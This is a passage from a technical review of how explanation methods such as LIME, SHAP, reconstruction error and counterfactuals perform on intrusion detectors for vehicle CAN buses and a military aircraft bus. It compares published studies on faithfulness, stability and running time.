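Here x is the flagged message, f is the detector's output for one class, and G is the set of simple models to choose from. An altered copy is z, and z′ is its row of 1s and 0s. The loss L adds up the squared errors of the simple model g over all copies, each multiplied by its weight πₓ(z). D is the distance between the copy and the original message, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity. In the original version of LIME, it is infinite for any model with more than K non-zero coefficients, which keeps the explanation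 short enough to read. Solving this exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose K features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested faithfulness on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any decision, so the words behind each decision were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. The paper also warns that a linear model may fit badly if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. A program could measure the fit on LIME's altered copies of the input and show it to the user, but none of the vehicle studies discussed below reports it.

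### Model queries and measured times

LIME queries the model once for each altered copy. The library makes 5,000 copies by default, so explaining one alarm takes 5,000 queries, regardless of how many features the detector uses. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies in their own experiments. On a laptop, they ran 5,000 queries of a random forest with 1,000 trees in less than 3 seconds.

The FPGA classifier described earlier takes 0.25 ms per query, so 5,000 queries would take 1.25 seconds, or about 2.75 seconds if the chip also had to keep checking the Hyundai's traffic. That is fast enough for an operator but too slow for an automatic response.

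KernelSHAP would need an estimated 211,200 queries for KD-XVAE with 100 background rows, 42 times as many as LIME. With a single background row, it would need only 2,112, fewer than LIME. A small background set could explain why Taheri and colleagues found SHAP only 1.8 times slower than LIME in their simulated fleet.

Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024), in *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, timed both methods on VeReMi, a simulated dataset of messages that vehicles broadcast to one another. Their detectors read each vehicle's position and speed in three dimensions, not CAN traffic. They do not name the computer, and the times are not in-vehicle measurements. They report minutes per batch, which convert to these seconds per explanation:

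| Detector | SHAP, batch of 500 | SHAP, batch of 10,000 | LIME, batch of 500 | LIME, batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.09 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.22 | 3.2 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Neural network | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.30 | 5.6 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Support vector machine | 2.3 | 40 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| AdaBoost | 0.14 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

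Nazat and colleagues conclude that LIME is generally faster, but in the small batches SHAP was faster for four of the six detectors. When the batch became 20 times as large, SHAP's time per explanation rose by a factor of about 15 to 21 for every detector except the neural network, while LIME's mostly stayed the same. SHAP most likely slowed down because the background set grew along with the batch. A vehicle that explains one alarm at a time could avoid most of the slowdown by using a small, fixed background set.

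### A CAN detector explained by a language model

Lee and Rew (2025), in *Vision-Language Model-Based Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations Analysis*, applied LIME to a CAN detector and used a language model to turn the results into text. The detector is LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, as XGBoost does. It uses the eight data bytes of a single message to classify it as normal traffic or one of the four attacks in the Car-Hacking recordings. Lee and Rew used 818,440 of the recorded messages, 70% of them for training.

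The detector reached 96.53% accuracy on a dataset where 86% of messages are normal. Eight of the 13 classifiers compared scored 96.52% or 96.53%. These nearly identical scores suggest that the input limits accuracy, probably because some normal and injected messages carry the same eight bytes. The input doesn't include the identifier or the timing, so LIME cannot attribute an alarm to either, even for flooding, where they are the most obvious signs.

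The main example is a message that the detector classified as fuzzing with a probability of 0.83. The bytes are numbered from 0:

| Condition that the message meets | LIME weight for fuzzing |
|---|---|
| Byte 6 above 10 | +0.437 |
| Byte 2 above 96 | +0.244 |
| Byte 5 above 127 | +0.227 |
| Byte 7 between 1 and 109 | +0.068 |
| Byte 3 between 21 and 137 | +0.049 |
| Byte 4 between 17 and 107 | −0.005 |
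| Byte 0 between 1 and 8 | −0.061 |
| Byte 1 equal to 0 | −0.106 |

Byte 6 had the value 78. According to the linear model, copies in which it stays above 10 have a fuzzing probability 0.437 higher than copies in which it drops to 10 or less. This is plausible because, if the ranges are quartiles, at most a quarter of training messages have a byte 6 above 10, whereas a random byte exceeds 10 in 96% of cases. Bytes 2 and 5, for which the corresponding chances are 62% and 50%, have smaller weights.

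Lee and Rew then gave the chart to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The prompt also contained LIME's conditions and weights as text, so the model could copy the numbers without reading the chart. In addition, the prompt included a ranking of the bytes by how often LightGBM's trees use them, with byte 6 first and byte 0 second. GPT-4o correctly pointed out that byte 0 mattered little for this message despite its high overall rank. When Lee and Rew left out the ranking, the text lacked this comparison.

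But GPT-4o also treated the cut-offs, such as 10 and 96, as evidence of how LightGBM's decision trees work, which Lee and Rew praise as an understanding of the detector's logic. The LIME library writes conditions in this format for any kind of detector and by default takes the cut-offs from the training data, so the same numbers would appear if the detector were a neural network. This part of GPT-4o's text is fluent but unfaithful to the detector, and a reader who doesn't know LIME could not notice.

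Lee and Rew reviewed the text themselves for clarity, coherence and agreement with the chart, and surveyed ten researchers in communications and cybersecurity. Eight of the ten were satisfied or very satisfied with the text overall, and six with its accuracy. Neither method compares the text with what the detector computes, so both can miss an error like the one about the cut-offs.

They report no running times for LIME or GPT-4o. They acknowledge that the language model may be too demanding for a vehicle's computer and plan to test smaller ones. A vehicle could instead send the LIME weights, which are only a few numbers, to a server that runs the language model.

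### A residual network and an earlier vehicle-to-vehicle study

Kibriya, Siddiqa and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid deep learning and residual connection-based architecture for intrusion detection*, used LIME on a neural network with 24,026 parameters. A residual connection carries one layer's output past several others and adds it back later, which makes training more stable. The network reads the timestamp, identifier and eight data bytes of one message. Kibriya and colleagues trained a separate version for each attack in the Car-Hacking recordings and report about 99.99% accuracy.

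They describe the LIME results in words:

- **Flooding:** several data bytes, including bytes 3 and 5.
- **Fuzzing:** unusual values in certain data bytes.
- **Engine speed spoofing:** the identifier and other fields.
- **Gear spoofing:** data bytes related to gear control.

For normal messages, LIME also highlighted the identifier and data bytes.

For flooding, Kibriya and colleagues interpret the highlighted bytes as signs of congestion or high traffic volume. LIME cannot support that conclusion, because the data bytes in a single message do not indicate how many other messages are on the bus. The network more likely learned to recognize the contents typical of flooding messages in this dataset. An attacker who floods the bus with different data might then be harder to detect, which would be worth testing.

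Kibriya and colleagues did not measure how long LIME took. Judging by the layer sizes, I estimate that 5,000 queries would require roughly 600 million multiplications, compared with an estimated 350 million for KernelSHAP on the much smaller KD-XVAE classifier, so fewer queries do not always mean less computation. They repeated their experiments with three random seeds, which changed the data split and the detector's training, but they did not test whether LIME gives the same explanation twice.

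An earlier study, *Achieving model explainability for intrusion detection in VANETs with LIME* (Hassan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), concerns networks in which vehicles communicate by radio, but its data come from a public collection of denial-of-service attacks on web servers. A random forest distinguished normal traffic from the traffic of two attack tools, Hulk and Slowloris, with 99.84% accuracy. The features LIME ranked as most important included the minimum segment size, the packet rate and the destination port, none of which exists on a CAN bus.

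Hassan and colleagues suggest that the minimum segment size can indicate certain attacks. In their example its value is 32, which is also the length in bytes of a common type of packet header. The feature may therefore reflect the sending computer's settings rather than the attack. They list low computing requirements among the benefits of their system but do not report how long LIME takes to run.

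### Why two runs on the same alarm can differ

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run fits the linear model to different data. If two features have nearly equal weights, their order can switch. When LIME keeps only a few features, a feature can also drop out of the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies have little weight, but close copies can be rare. Suppose a detector reads eight bytes, each with four equally common ranges. Each byte stays in its original range in a quarter of the copies, so only about 2 of 5,000 copies change at most one byte. If σ is very small, the explanation depends almost entirely on those two copies.

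Nazat and colleagues measured how stable the explanations were by explaining the same input several times and counting how many of the top features stayed the same. They used VeReMi and a second dataset, Sensor, which has ten features such as speed, lane alignment and message frequency. On Sensor, 80% of LIME's top five features recurred for the neural network and AdaBoost, but only 20% did for nearest neighbours, the lowest share. Picking five of the ten features at random in each of three runs would leave 25% in common on average. SHAP was more stable than LIME for four of the six detectors, but less stable for the decision tree, at 40% compared with 60%.

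The kernel width can change the explanation even without any sampling noise. Consider a detector that recognises flooding from either of two signs, the identifier 000h or a very short interval between messages. One sign alone raises the output by 0.80, and having both adds nothing more. An unusual data byte adds another 0.10. With a baseline of 0.05, a message with all three features gets 0.95. If LIME uses each of the eight possible combinations once, and the squared distance is the number of changed features, the weights are:

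| Kernel width σ | Identifier | Interval | Data byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

With a small σ, LIME gives the most weight to copies with a single change. Changing only the identifier or only the interval has no effect because the other still raises the alarm, so the data byte ranks first. With a larger σ, copies that change both the identifier and the interval get more weight, and the data byte falls to last place.

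By default, the library sets σ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features and uses the square root of the weight given by the formula above. A copy in which every feature has left its range still has 41% of the weight of an unchanged copy, so the default explanation is much less local than the method's name suggests.

Fixing the random seed makes the library draw the same copies every time, so an investigator can reproduce an explanation exactly, provided the detector, training data and software versions are also the same. It does not make the explanation more accurate. A different seed would be just as valid and might put another feature first, which a fixed seed hides. Fixing the seed also does not help in choosing σ or guarantee that two almost identical messages get similar explanations.

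A better check is to run LIME with several seeds and see which features stay at the top. Ten runs would take 50,000 queries, or 12.5 seconds on the FPGA classifier. Using more copies also helps, but halving the random error takes about four times as many copies.

### Different rankings on the same driving data

Nazat and Abdallah (2024), in *XAI-based Feature Ensemble for Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ranked the features of VeReMi and Sensor with both methods. They trained six types of detector on each dataset to separate normal from anomalous vehicles. To get one ranking per detector, they averaged the size of each feature's SHAP value or LIME weight over many inputs, ignoring the sign. These features came first:

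| Detector | VeReMi, SHAP | VeReMi, LIME | Sensor, SHAP | Sensor, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | x position | y speed | Lane alignment | Location |
| Random forest | x position | y speed | Lane alignment | Correlation |
| Neural network | x position | y position | Consistency | Consistency |
| Nearest neighbours | y speed | y speed | Lane alignment | Location |
| Support vector machine | y position | x speed | Consistency | Correlation |
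| AdaBoost | y position | y speed | Lane alignment | Location |

LIME and SHAP gave different top features in 10 of the 12 cases. On VeReMi the disagreement is limited, since both methods always rank vertical position and vertical speed last. It is much larger on Sensor, where "Location", which records whether a message reached its intended destination, ranked first with LIME and last with SHAP for the same three detectors. But for the neural network, the two rankings are identical in all ten places. No other detector's rankings match nearly as closely, so a copying error is possible.

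The paper's summary table lists Location as SHAP's top feature on Sensor, but in the paper's detailed rankings Location is between eighth and tenth for every detector. The comparison here uses the detailed rankings.

### How both rankings can be correct

Some of the disagreement probably comes from random sampling, but SHAP and LIME can disagree even without it because they define a feature's importance differently. A SHAP value depends on how the feature's actual value compares with the background. A LIME weight measures what happens when the feature leaves its current range, regardless of how often that occurs.

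Suppose Location is 1 in 95% of records and 0 in the rest, and switching it always changes the detector's output by 0.20. LIME gives it a weight of magnitude 0.20 in every record. SHAP gives it a magnitude of only 0.01 when it has its usual value, because most of the background data has the same value, and 0.19 when it has the rare one. SHAP's average magnitude across all records is therefore 0.019. A feature that averages 0.10 with LIME and 0.05 with SHAP would rank below Location in LIME's list and above it in SHAP's.

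The Sensor results fit this explanation. Location, correlation and consistency are the only features with just two possible values. LIME ranks them as the top three for four of the six detectors, while SHAP ranks location and correlation among the bottom three for all six. Nazat and Abdallah do not report how often each value occurs, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

SHAP and LIME can also disagree when features act in combination. In the flooding example, SHAP divides the whole rise in the detector's output, from 0.05 to 0.95, among the features, giving 0.40 each to the identifier and the interval and 0.10 to the data byte. LIME with a small σ ranks the data byte first because it is the only feature that changes the output on its own. An investigator who wants to know what made the message suspicious needs the SHAP result, but LIME is more useful for an engineer checking whether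 the detector would still catch the attack if one sign of it were missing.

Nazat and Abdallah respond to the disagreement by merging the rankings from SHAP, LIME and a third method called DALEX. A feature gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The merged list may help in choosing features for a new detector, but it does not explain any particular alarm because it mixes different measures and six detectors. For a single alarm, showing both the SHAP and LIME results would be more informative, along with SHAP's background set and LIME's kernel width.

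## Explaining alarms from reconstruction error on a car and an aircraft

An autoencoder reconstructs every value in its input, so the reconstruction error shows which values it reconstructed badly. A detector can report the worst of these as an explanation without querying the model again. X-CANIDS, which Jeong and colleagues built for a 2017 Hyundai Sonata, works this way. AnoMili, a system for military aircraft, also detects attacks with an autoencoder but fits a second model to explain each alarm.

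### How X-CANIDS finds a suspect signal

The Sonata's chassis bus carries 688 signals. Jeong and colleagues removed the ones that never change, which a simple rule can monitor, and the checksums and counters, which are easy to predict. That left 107 signals from 35 of the 62 identifiers. They then scaled each signal to between 0 and 1, using the minimum and maximum in the CAN database. Limits taken from the training data would be riskier, because a forged value could lie outside them.

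A window of 150 samples contains 16,050 numbers, which the autoencoder compresses to 250 and then rebuilds. Its main layers are bidirectional LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), or BiLSTMs, which read a sequence step by step in both directions and keep a memory of the steps already read. Of the six layer types that Jeong and colleagues tried, BiLSTM gave the smallest reconstruction error. The network has about 1.13 million parameters, roughly 180 times as many as the FPGA classifier described earlier.

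For each signal i, the detector averages the squared error over the window:

lᵢ = (1/w) Σⱼ (Sⱼᵢ − S′ⱼᵢ)²

Here w is 150, Sⱼᵢ is the scaled value of signal i in sample j, and S′ⱼᵢ is the rebuilt value. Some signals are harder to rebuild than others even in normal traffic, so each has its own threshold, the mean of its error over the training windows plus three standard deviations:

θᵢ = mean(lᵢ) + 3σᵢ

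The detector then divides the error by the threshold:

rᵢ = lᵢ / θᵢ

It raises an alarm if the largest of the 107 ratios exceeds 28.2, and the signal with that ratio is the suspect.

Suppose an attacker forges the vehicle speed, and the forged value differs from the rebuilt one by a fifth of the signal's range in every sample. The error is 0.2² = 0.04. With invented values for two other signals, the calculation looks like this:

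| Signal | Mean error in training | Standard deviation | Threshold | Error in this window | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 100 |
| Engine speed | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.012 | 20 |
| Steering angle | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 | 0.050 | 5 |

The ratio of 100 raises the alarm and identifies vehicle speed as the suspected signal. Steering angle has the largest error, but its error is usually large, so dividing by the threshold ranks it last.

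Jeong and colleagues chose a threshold of 28.2 because 99.3% of the windows from a separate attack-free drive stayed below it. At 200 windows per second, the other 0.7% would amount to 84 windows a minute. The detector did better on the test drive, where its precision of about 99.93% for most attacks works out to roughly eight false-alarm windows per minute of normal driving. These probably came in a few bursts, since neighbouring windows share 149 of their 150 samples. Every false alarm also comes with a suspect signal, so an analyst can't take the presence of one as a sign of a real attack.

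### Six attacks on a recorded drive

Jeong and colleagues show the explanations for six attacks that they inserted into the recording of the test drive:

| Attack | Target | Suspect signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Random messages | Odometer |
| Fabrication | Engine speed in a diagnostic message, 556h | The forged signal |
| Fabrication | Message 162h | An engine speed signal in that message |
| Masquerade | Vehicle speed for the dashboard, in 316h | The forged signal |
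| Suspension | Message 556h | A speed signal in that message, some of the time |
| Fabrication | Coolant temperature, in 329h | The forged signal |

The suspect signal was the correct one for the fabrication and masquerade attacks. Related signals also had high ratios. When the attacker forged the engine speed in message 556h, three other engine speed signals had high ratios too, and the forged vehicle speed raised the ratios of all four wheel speeds. This pattern shows an analyst which readings contradict each other.

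During fuzzing, almost every signal exceeded the limit, yet the odometer always ranked first. This is probably because an odometer hardly changes within 0.75 seconds. Its normal error and its threshold are therefore tiny, so a random value produces a very large ratio. The odometer also ranked high when Dresch and colleagues applied SHAP to these recordings. Jeong and colleagues argue that an expert would still recognise fuzzing from the many simultaneous errors. This is plausible, but the expert would need the full list of ratios. A driver or an automatic response that received only the top signal would be misled.

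In the suspension attack on message 556h, the explanation pointed to the right message but did not show that it had stopped arriving, because the detector's input contains no timing information. The message's last speed value, 68 km/h, stayed in the buffer, so the ratio for that signal exceeded the limit only while the car was travelling at a different speed. Averaged over the 35 identifiers, X-CANIDS caught only 33% of the windows affected by suspension. Jeong and colleagues suggest adding the interval between messages as a feature, which would also be easy for an expert to interpret.

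Some attacks got no explanation because the detector missed them. When the attacker forged message 381h, which normally comes from the power steering, the detector caught only 4% of the affected windows.

Six examples from one car are too few to estimate how often the suspect signal is the right one. Jeong and colleagues tested detection on 126 attack datasets, 105 of which have a single known target message. For these, they could have counted how often the suspect signal belonged to the target message, but they don't report this.

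### Explanation time compared with detection time

The explanation takes almost no extra time. The detector already has to compute all 107 ratios and find the largest one to decide whether to raise an alarm, so the only extra step is to output the name of the signal with that ratio.

Detection is much slower. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, the autoencoder takes 33.5 ms to process a batch of eight windows, or 4.18 ms per window. Preparing the input adds 4.8 ms. A window can also wait up to 35 ms for its batch to fill, which gives the 38 to 73 ms mentioned earlier. With smaller batches, the detector would fall behind, because a batch of four still takes about 35 ms and four new windows arrive every 20 ms. The time per batch barely changes between 4 and 32 windows, probably because the LSTM layers have to process the 150 samples in order.

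Because of this delay, Jeong and colleagues consider X-CANIDS too slow for an automatic response. If an attacker sends a forged message every 10 ms, four to seven could reach their target before the alert.

The actual delay can be longer than the latency figure, which leaves out the time an attack needs to fill enough of the window. In the worked example, each forged sample adds 0.04/150 to the error for vehicle speed, and the ratio passes 28.2 only after 43 samples, or 215 ms. For the forged engine speed, the ratio reached about 10,000, so a single forged sample could be enough to pass 28.2.

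Neither LIME nor KernelSHAP has published timings on this detector, but the measured throughput allows an estimate. The Jetson processes 239 windows per second in batches of eight and 2,010 in batches of 1,024. The table treats all 150 samples of a signal as one feature, so there are 107 features. KernelSHAP's default is then 2 × 107 + 2,048 = 2,262 coalitions. The times are illustrations, not measurements, and assume that the Jetson does nothing else:

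| Method | Extra model queries | At 239 per second | At 2,010 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 0 | almost none | almost none |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 5,000 | 21 s | 2.5 s |
| KernelSHAP, 1 background window | 2,262 | 9.5 s | 1.1 s |
| KernelSHAP, 100 background windows | 226,200 | 16 min | 1.9 min |

If each of the 16,050 numbers were a separate feature, KernelSHAP with 100 background windows would take 28 minutes even at the higher speed. Running at that speed also delays monitoring, because a batch of 1,024 occupies the graphics processor for half a second while about 100 new windows wait. A remote operator could wait 2.5 seconds for LIME, but to keep monitoring during that time, the vehicle would need a second processor or have to send the window to a server.

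### Why the largest error can point to the wrong signal

The decoder rebuilds each signal from the compressed code, which mixes information from all the signals. A forged value changes the code, so it can also make the reconstruction of a genuine signal less accurate.

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, constructed autoencoders by hand to show that the reconstruction error can appear at a genuine value instead of the forged one. Suppose normal data always satisfy A + B = C, with A = 0.35, B = 0.24 and C = 0.59, and an attacker changes C to 0.90. One autoencoder stores A and B and computes C as their sum. It rebuilds C as 0.59, so the error of 0.31 appears at C, the forged value. Another stores B and C and computes A as C − B. It copies the forged C and rebuilds A as 0.66, so the error of 0.31 appears at A, which is genuine.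 Both autoencoders rebuild normal data without error, so their performance on normal traffic would not reveal which one points to the forged value.

In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) measured how often this happens with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear relative of the autoencoder. The data were specifications of 2004 car models, such as price, weight and engine size, not network traffic. Takeishi took 87 cars and replaced one of their 11 features at a time with the highest value in the test set. The altered feature had the largest error in only 32% of the trials. In one example, Takeishi altered the car's weight, but the engine size had the largest error.

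Physical systems add another source of confusion, because other parts react to the forged value. Fung, Zeng and Bauer studied this in industrial control systems in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), using real attacks on two water systems and simulated ones on a chemical plant. Their neural networks predict the next reading of each sensor and actuator from the previous 50, and the prediction error serves the same purpose as the reconstruction error. The manipulated reading had the largest error in 24% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the network, and wasn't among the ten largest in at least a quarter of them.

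The timing of the alarm explains part of this. If an alarm comes immediately, the window still holds mostly normal data, but if it comes late, the disturbance has spread to other readings. In one attack on a water treatment plant, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which made the plant shut down part of its process. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, by which time many other readings had drifted from their predicted values.

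The X-CANIDS results avoid this problem because Jeong and colleagues inserted forged values into a finished recording, so no ECU could react to them. In a real attack on a moving car, a forged speed might cause the transmission to shift or the power steering to change its assistance, and more signals would then look unusual.

A simulated attack on a connected vehicle had this effect. *A Real-time Explainable Anomaly Detection System for Connected Vehicles* (2022), by Nguyen, Nguyen and Chacko, presents REXAD, an LSTM autoencoder that monitors speed, steering and the distance to the right side of the road. They attacked the steering of a moving car in a driving simulator. In their main example, the attacker turned the wheel in small steps until the car left the road. Steering and distance both had large errors, and the paper recommends that an inspector look at the distance first, even though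 it changed only because the forged steering moved the car.

REXAD also subtracts the threshold from the error instead of dividing by it, which can change how features are ranked. With its published thresholds of 0.0053 for speed and 0.02 for distance, errors of 0.0153 and 0.035 exceed them by 0.010 and 0.015, so distance comes first. Dividing gives ratios of 2.9 and 1.75, so speed comes first. Neither choice is obviously correct, and an analyst needs to know which one the system uses.

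Nguyen and colleagues report a response time of 8 ms on a cloud desktop with two processor cores. They give no separate time for the explanation, which only requires comparing three errors with three thresholds. The delay before REXAD detected the gradual attacks was much longer, averaging 300 to 400 ms.

### Applying SHAP to an autoencoder

SHAP could in principle trace a reconstruction error back to the signals that caused it. But SHAP explains a single number, and an autoencoder outputs as many numbers as it receives. Someone has to choose which number to explain, and that choice changes what the explanation means.

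The simplest quantity to explain is the total reconstruction error, the sum of the errors over all features. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) does this for attacks on ordinary computer networks. One attack had an error of 0.731 and the baseline was 0.025, so the SHAP values divide the difference of 0.706 among the features, showing which ones made the input unusual.

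In experiments by Antwarg and colleagues, the features with the highest SHAP values were mostly those with the largest reconstruction errors. They found this reassuring, but it also means that many thousands of queries may add little to the ranking X-CANIDS already has. In Takeishi's tests, however, Shapley values ranked the altered feature first in 48% of trials, compared with 32% for the raw error. On ten other datasets, the two measures often agreed closely but sometimes only moderately.

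The difference may come from how each method fills in absent features. Takeishi's method draws values that fit the features still present, while KernelSHAP does not. Takeishi points out that autoencoders are useful for detecting anomalies because the features depend on each other. If KernelSHAP replaces the vehicle speed but keeps the wheel speeds, the contradiction alone raises the reconstruction error. Takeishi could compute the fitting values exactly only because PCA is linear. A BiLSTM autoencoder would require an approximation.

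Antwarg and colleagues settled on another output, the rebuilt value of each badly rebuilt feature. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort the features by error and keep the worst ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 80%.
2. For each of these, run KernelSHAP on its rebuilt value to find which other features determined it.
3. Sort the SHAP values into those that pushed the rebuilt value away from the actual one, called contributing, and those that pulled it closer, called offsetting.

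Suppose a forged vehicle speed has the scaled value 0.50 and the autoencoder rebuilds it as 0.10. The average rebuilt speed over the background set is 0.25. KernelSHAP assigns −0.04 to each of the four wheel speeds and +0.01 to the engine speed, which together account for the drop from 0.25 to 0.10. The reported speed is higher than the rebuilt one, so the negative values contribute to the error and the positive value offsets part of it. The explanation is that the reported speed is too high for the wheel speeds. This is more informative than naming vehicle speed alone, but it does not show which reading is false.

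The tests on the hand-built autoencoders have the same limitation. Antwarg and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it contained all the related features (A, B and C in the example above). By that standard, all but seven of 5,000 explanations were correct, and a larger background set fixed those seven. But the correct answer is the same whether the attacker changed A, B or C, so the test shows that SHAP finds the broken relationship but not whether it can identify the forged value.

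The researchers also checked whether replacing the features in an explanation makes the input look more normal. On credit card data, replacing them with their average values lowered the mean error from 0.0252 to 0.0173 with SHAP and 0.0189 with LIME. Replacing a random set of features lowered it to 0.0181, so SHAP did slightly better than random selection and LIME did worse. In a separate trial at a car manufacturer, experts used the explanations to review 114 unusual warranty claims, which were unrelated to intrusions. The four experts interviewed found the explanations helpful, particularly for complicated claims.

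Antwarg and colleagues report no running times. They used 200 background examples, which on X-CANIDS would require about 452,000 queries and take almost four minutes at the Jetson's higher speed. Their published procedure repeats the calculation for every feature it explains. A better program could avoid most of this repetition, since each query returns the reconstructed values of all signals at once.

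For industrial systems, the extra computation did not make the manipulated reading easier to find at the moment of the alarm. Fung and colleagues applied SHAP to the reading with the largest error and ranked all readings by the result. The manipulated reading was on average 19% to 22% of the way down the list, compared with 14% to 19% when they sorted by error. When they started the window at the beginning of the attack, SHAP improved to about the same level as the raw errors. An operator doesn't know when an attack started, but a forensic analyst may be able to work it out and choose the window to match. Combining several methods gave the best results.

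Methods that use the detector's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, need far fewer runs of the model. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that integrated gradients, one such method, matched the labelled causes of anomalies better than SHAP or LIME, including on aircraft flight recordings. Fung and colleagues found that integrated gradients did no better than a plain gradient on industrial data. None of these studies tested it on CAN traffic.

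### AnoMili on a military aircraft bus

*AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) explains alarms on MIL-STD-1553, a bus standard that the US Department of Defense published in 1973 and that military aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35 use. Like CAN, the bus has no built-in security, but unlike CAN, it has a central controller that decides which device transmits and when. The controller polls up to 31 other devices on a fixed schedule, and its commands contain the address of the device that should send or receive data.

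AnoMili's main detector is an LSTM autoencoder that takes four messages at a time and checks the last one for anomalies. Each message has eight features: the sender's address and subaddress, the receiver's address and subaddress, the channel, whether the message is a special "mode command", the number of data words (but not their contents), and the time since the previous message. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the highest value it reached on normal validation data.

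AnoMili does not use the individual errors to explain the alarm. It builds a local substitute for the autoencoder, as LIME does, but with decision trees instead of a linear model:

1. It takes the suspicious message and ten sequences of normal messages from just before it.
2. It makes random but valid changes to the normal messages to get more examples, until normal and anomalous ones are balanced. The autoencoder's score determines the label of each example.
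3. It trains CatBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on these examples.
4. It applies TreeSHAP to the classifier and reports the most influential feature.

Two other modules complete the explanation. One uses the shape of the voltage signal to identify the device that really sent the message. The other, a small translation network, turns the suspicious message and the one before it into an English sentence.

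Levy and colleagues tested six attacks on real 1553 hardware in a laboratory:

| Attack | Most influential feature | Claimed sender | Actual sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake aircraft location sent to the cockpit display | Number of data words | Navigation | Navigation |
| Reset command sent to the weapons system | Mode command | Bus controller | Bus controller |
| Replay of the pilot's steering command | Time difference | Bus controller | Navigation |
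| Flood of steering commands | Time difference | Bus controller | Radar |
| Secret data leaked through commands to the lights | Destination address | Bus controller | Bus controller |
| Overload of the flight management system with data | Number of data words | Radar | Radar |

Most of these features make sense. A replayed command comes too soon after the original, and commands to the lighting controller have an unusual destination. The detector never reads the location in a message, so it can only have reacted to the form or timing of the message with the fake location. "Number of data words" may well be a faithful explanation of that alarm, but it gives the pilot no information about the false position. A fake location in a message of the usual length, sent at the usual time, would probably pass unnoticed.

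The generated sentences describe what a message normally means, not what is wrong with it. For the fake location, the sentence states that the navigation system sent the aircraft's location to the display, but not that the location was false. For the replay, it states twice that the bus controller sent a steering command, although the navigation system sent the second one. A pilot would have to combine the sentence with the actual sender and the influential feature to understand the attack.

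The most influential feature also describes the CatBoost model directly and the autoencoder only indirectly. The two models could give the same labels for different reasons, especially with so few examples. Levy and colleagues do not report how closely the substitute matches the autoencoder. They judge the explanations by comparing them with the attacks they designed.

They measured these average times on an Intel Core i7-8665U, a laptop processor, not on an aircraft computer:

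| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detecting an anomalous message | 1.27 ms |
| Finding the most influential feature | 0.99 ms |
| Identifying the actual sender | 0.03 ms |
| Translating one message into English | 10.2 ms |

Together, the three explanation steps take about 11 ms, or 21 ms if the network translates the two messages separately, which is easily fast enough for a pilot. Levy and colleagues do not state whether the 0.99 ms includes building the substitute model, but it probably covers only the TreeSHAP calculation. Balancing ten normal sequences against one anomaly takes at least nine more anomalous examples. Scoring those one at a time would already take 11 ms, and training CatBoost would add more time. The complete explanation could therefore take considerably longer than the times in the table imply.

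## Counterfactual explanations of CAN alarms: the RX-ADS study

X-CANIDS can report that the vehicle speed had the largest error, but not which speed would have passed as normal. A counterfactual explanation provides that information. It is an altered copy of the flagged input that differs as little as possible from the original and no longer raises the alarm. RX-ADS, a detector from Virginia Commonwealth University and Idaho National Laboratory, uses counterfactuals to explain its alarms on CAN traffic.

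### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. A program looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the flagged input, f is the detector's output and y′ is the output that the user wants, such as "normal". The first term penalises the wrong verdict and the second penalises the amount of change. The program raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

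d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k usually varies. Ten extra messages in a window count for little if windows often differ by 20 messages, and for a lot if they differ by one. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints*, list five desirable properties and a measure for each. Their own data describe business processes such as loan applications, but the properties also apply to CAN traffic:

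| Property | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The detector gives the other verdict | Whether f(x′) is the wanted class |
| Closeness | The total change is small | Average distance between x and x′ |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Number of features with a new value |
| Plausibility | The result resembles real data | Distance from x′ to the nearest recorded example |
| Diversity | Several counterfactuals offer real alternatives | Average distance between pairs of them |

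No search can maximise all five. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) notes that diversity conflicts with closeness, and *NICE* (2021) describes a similar conflict between sparsity and plausibility. On a CAN bus, changing a single feature of a window often produces a combination of values that never occurs in normal traffic.

### A different question from the one SHAP answers

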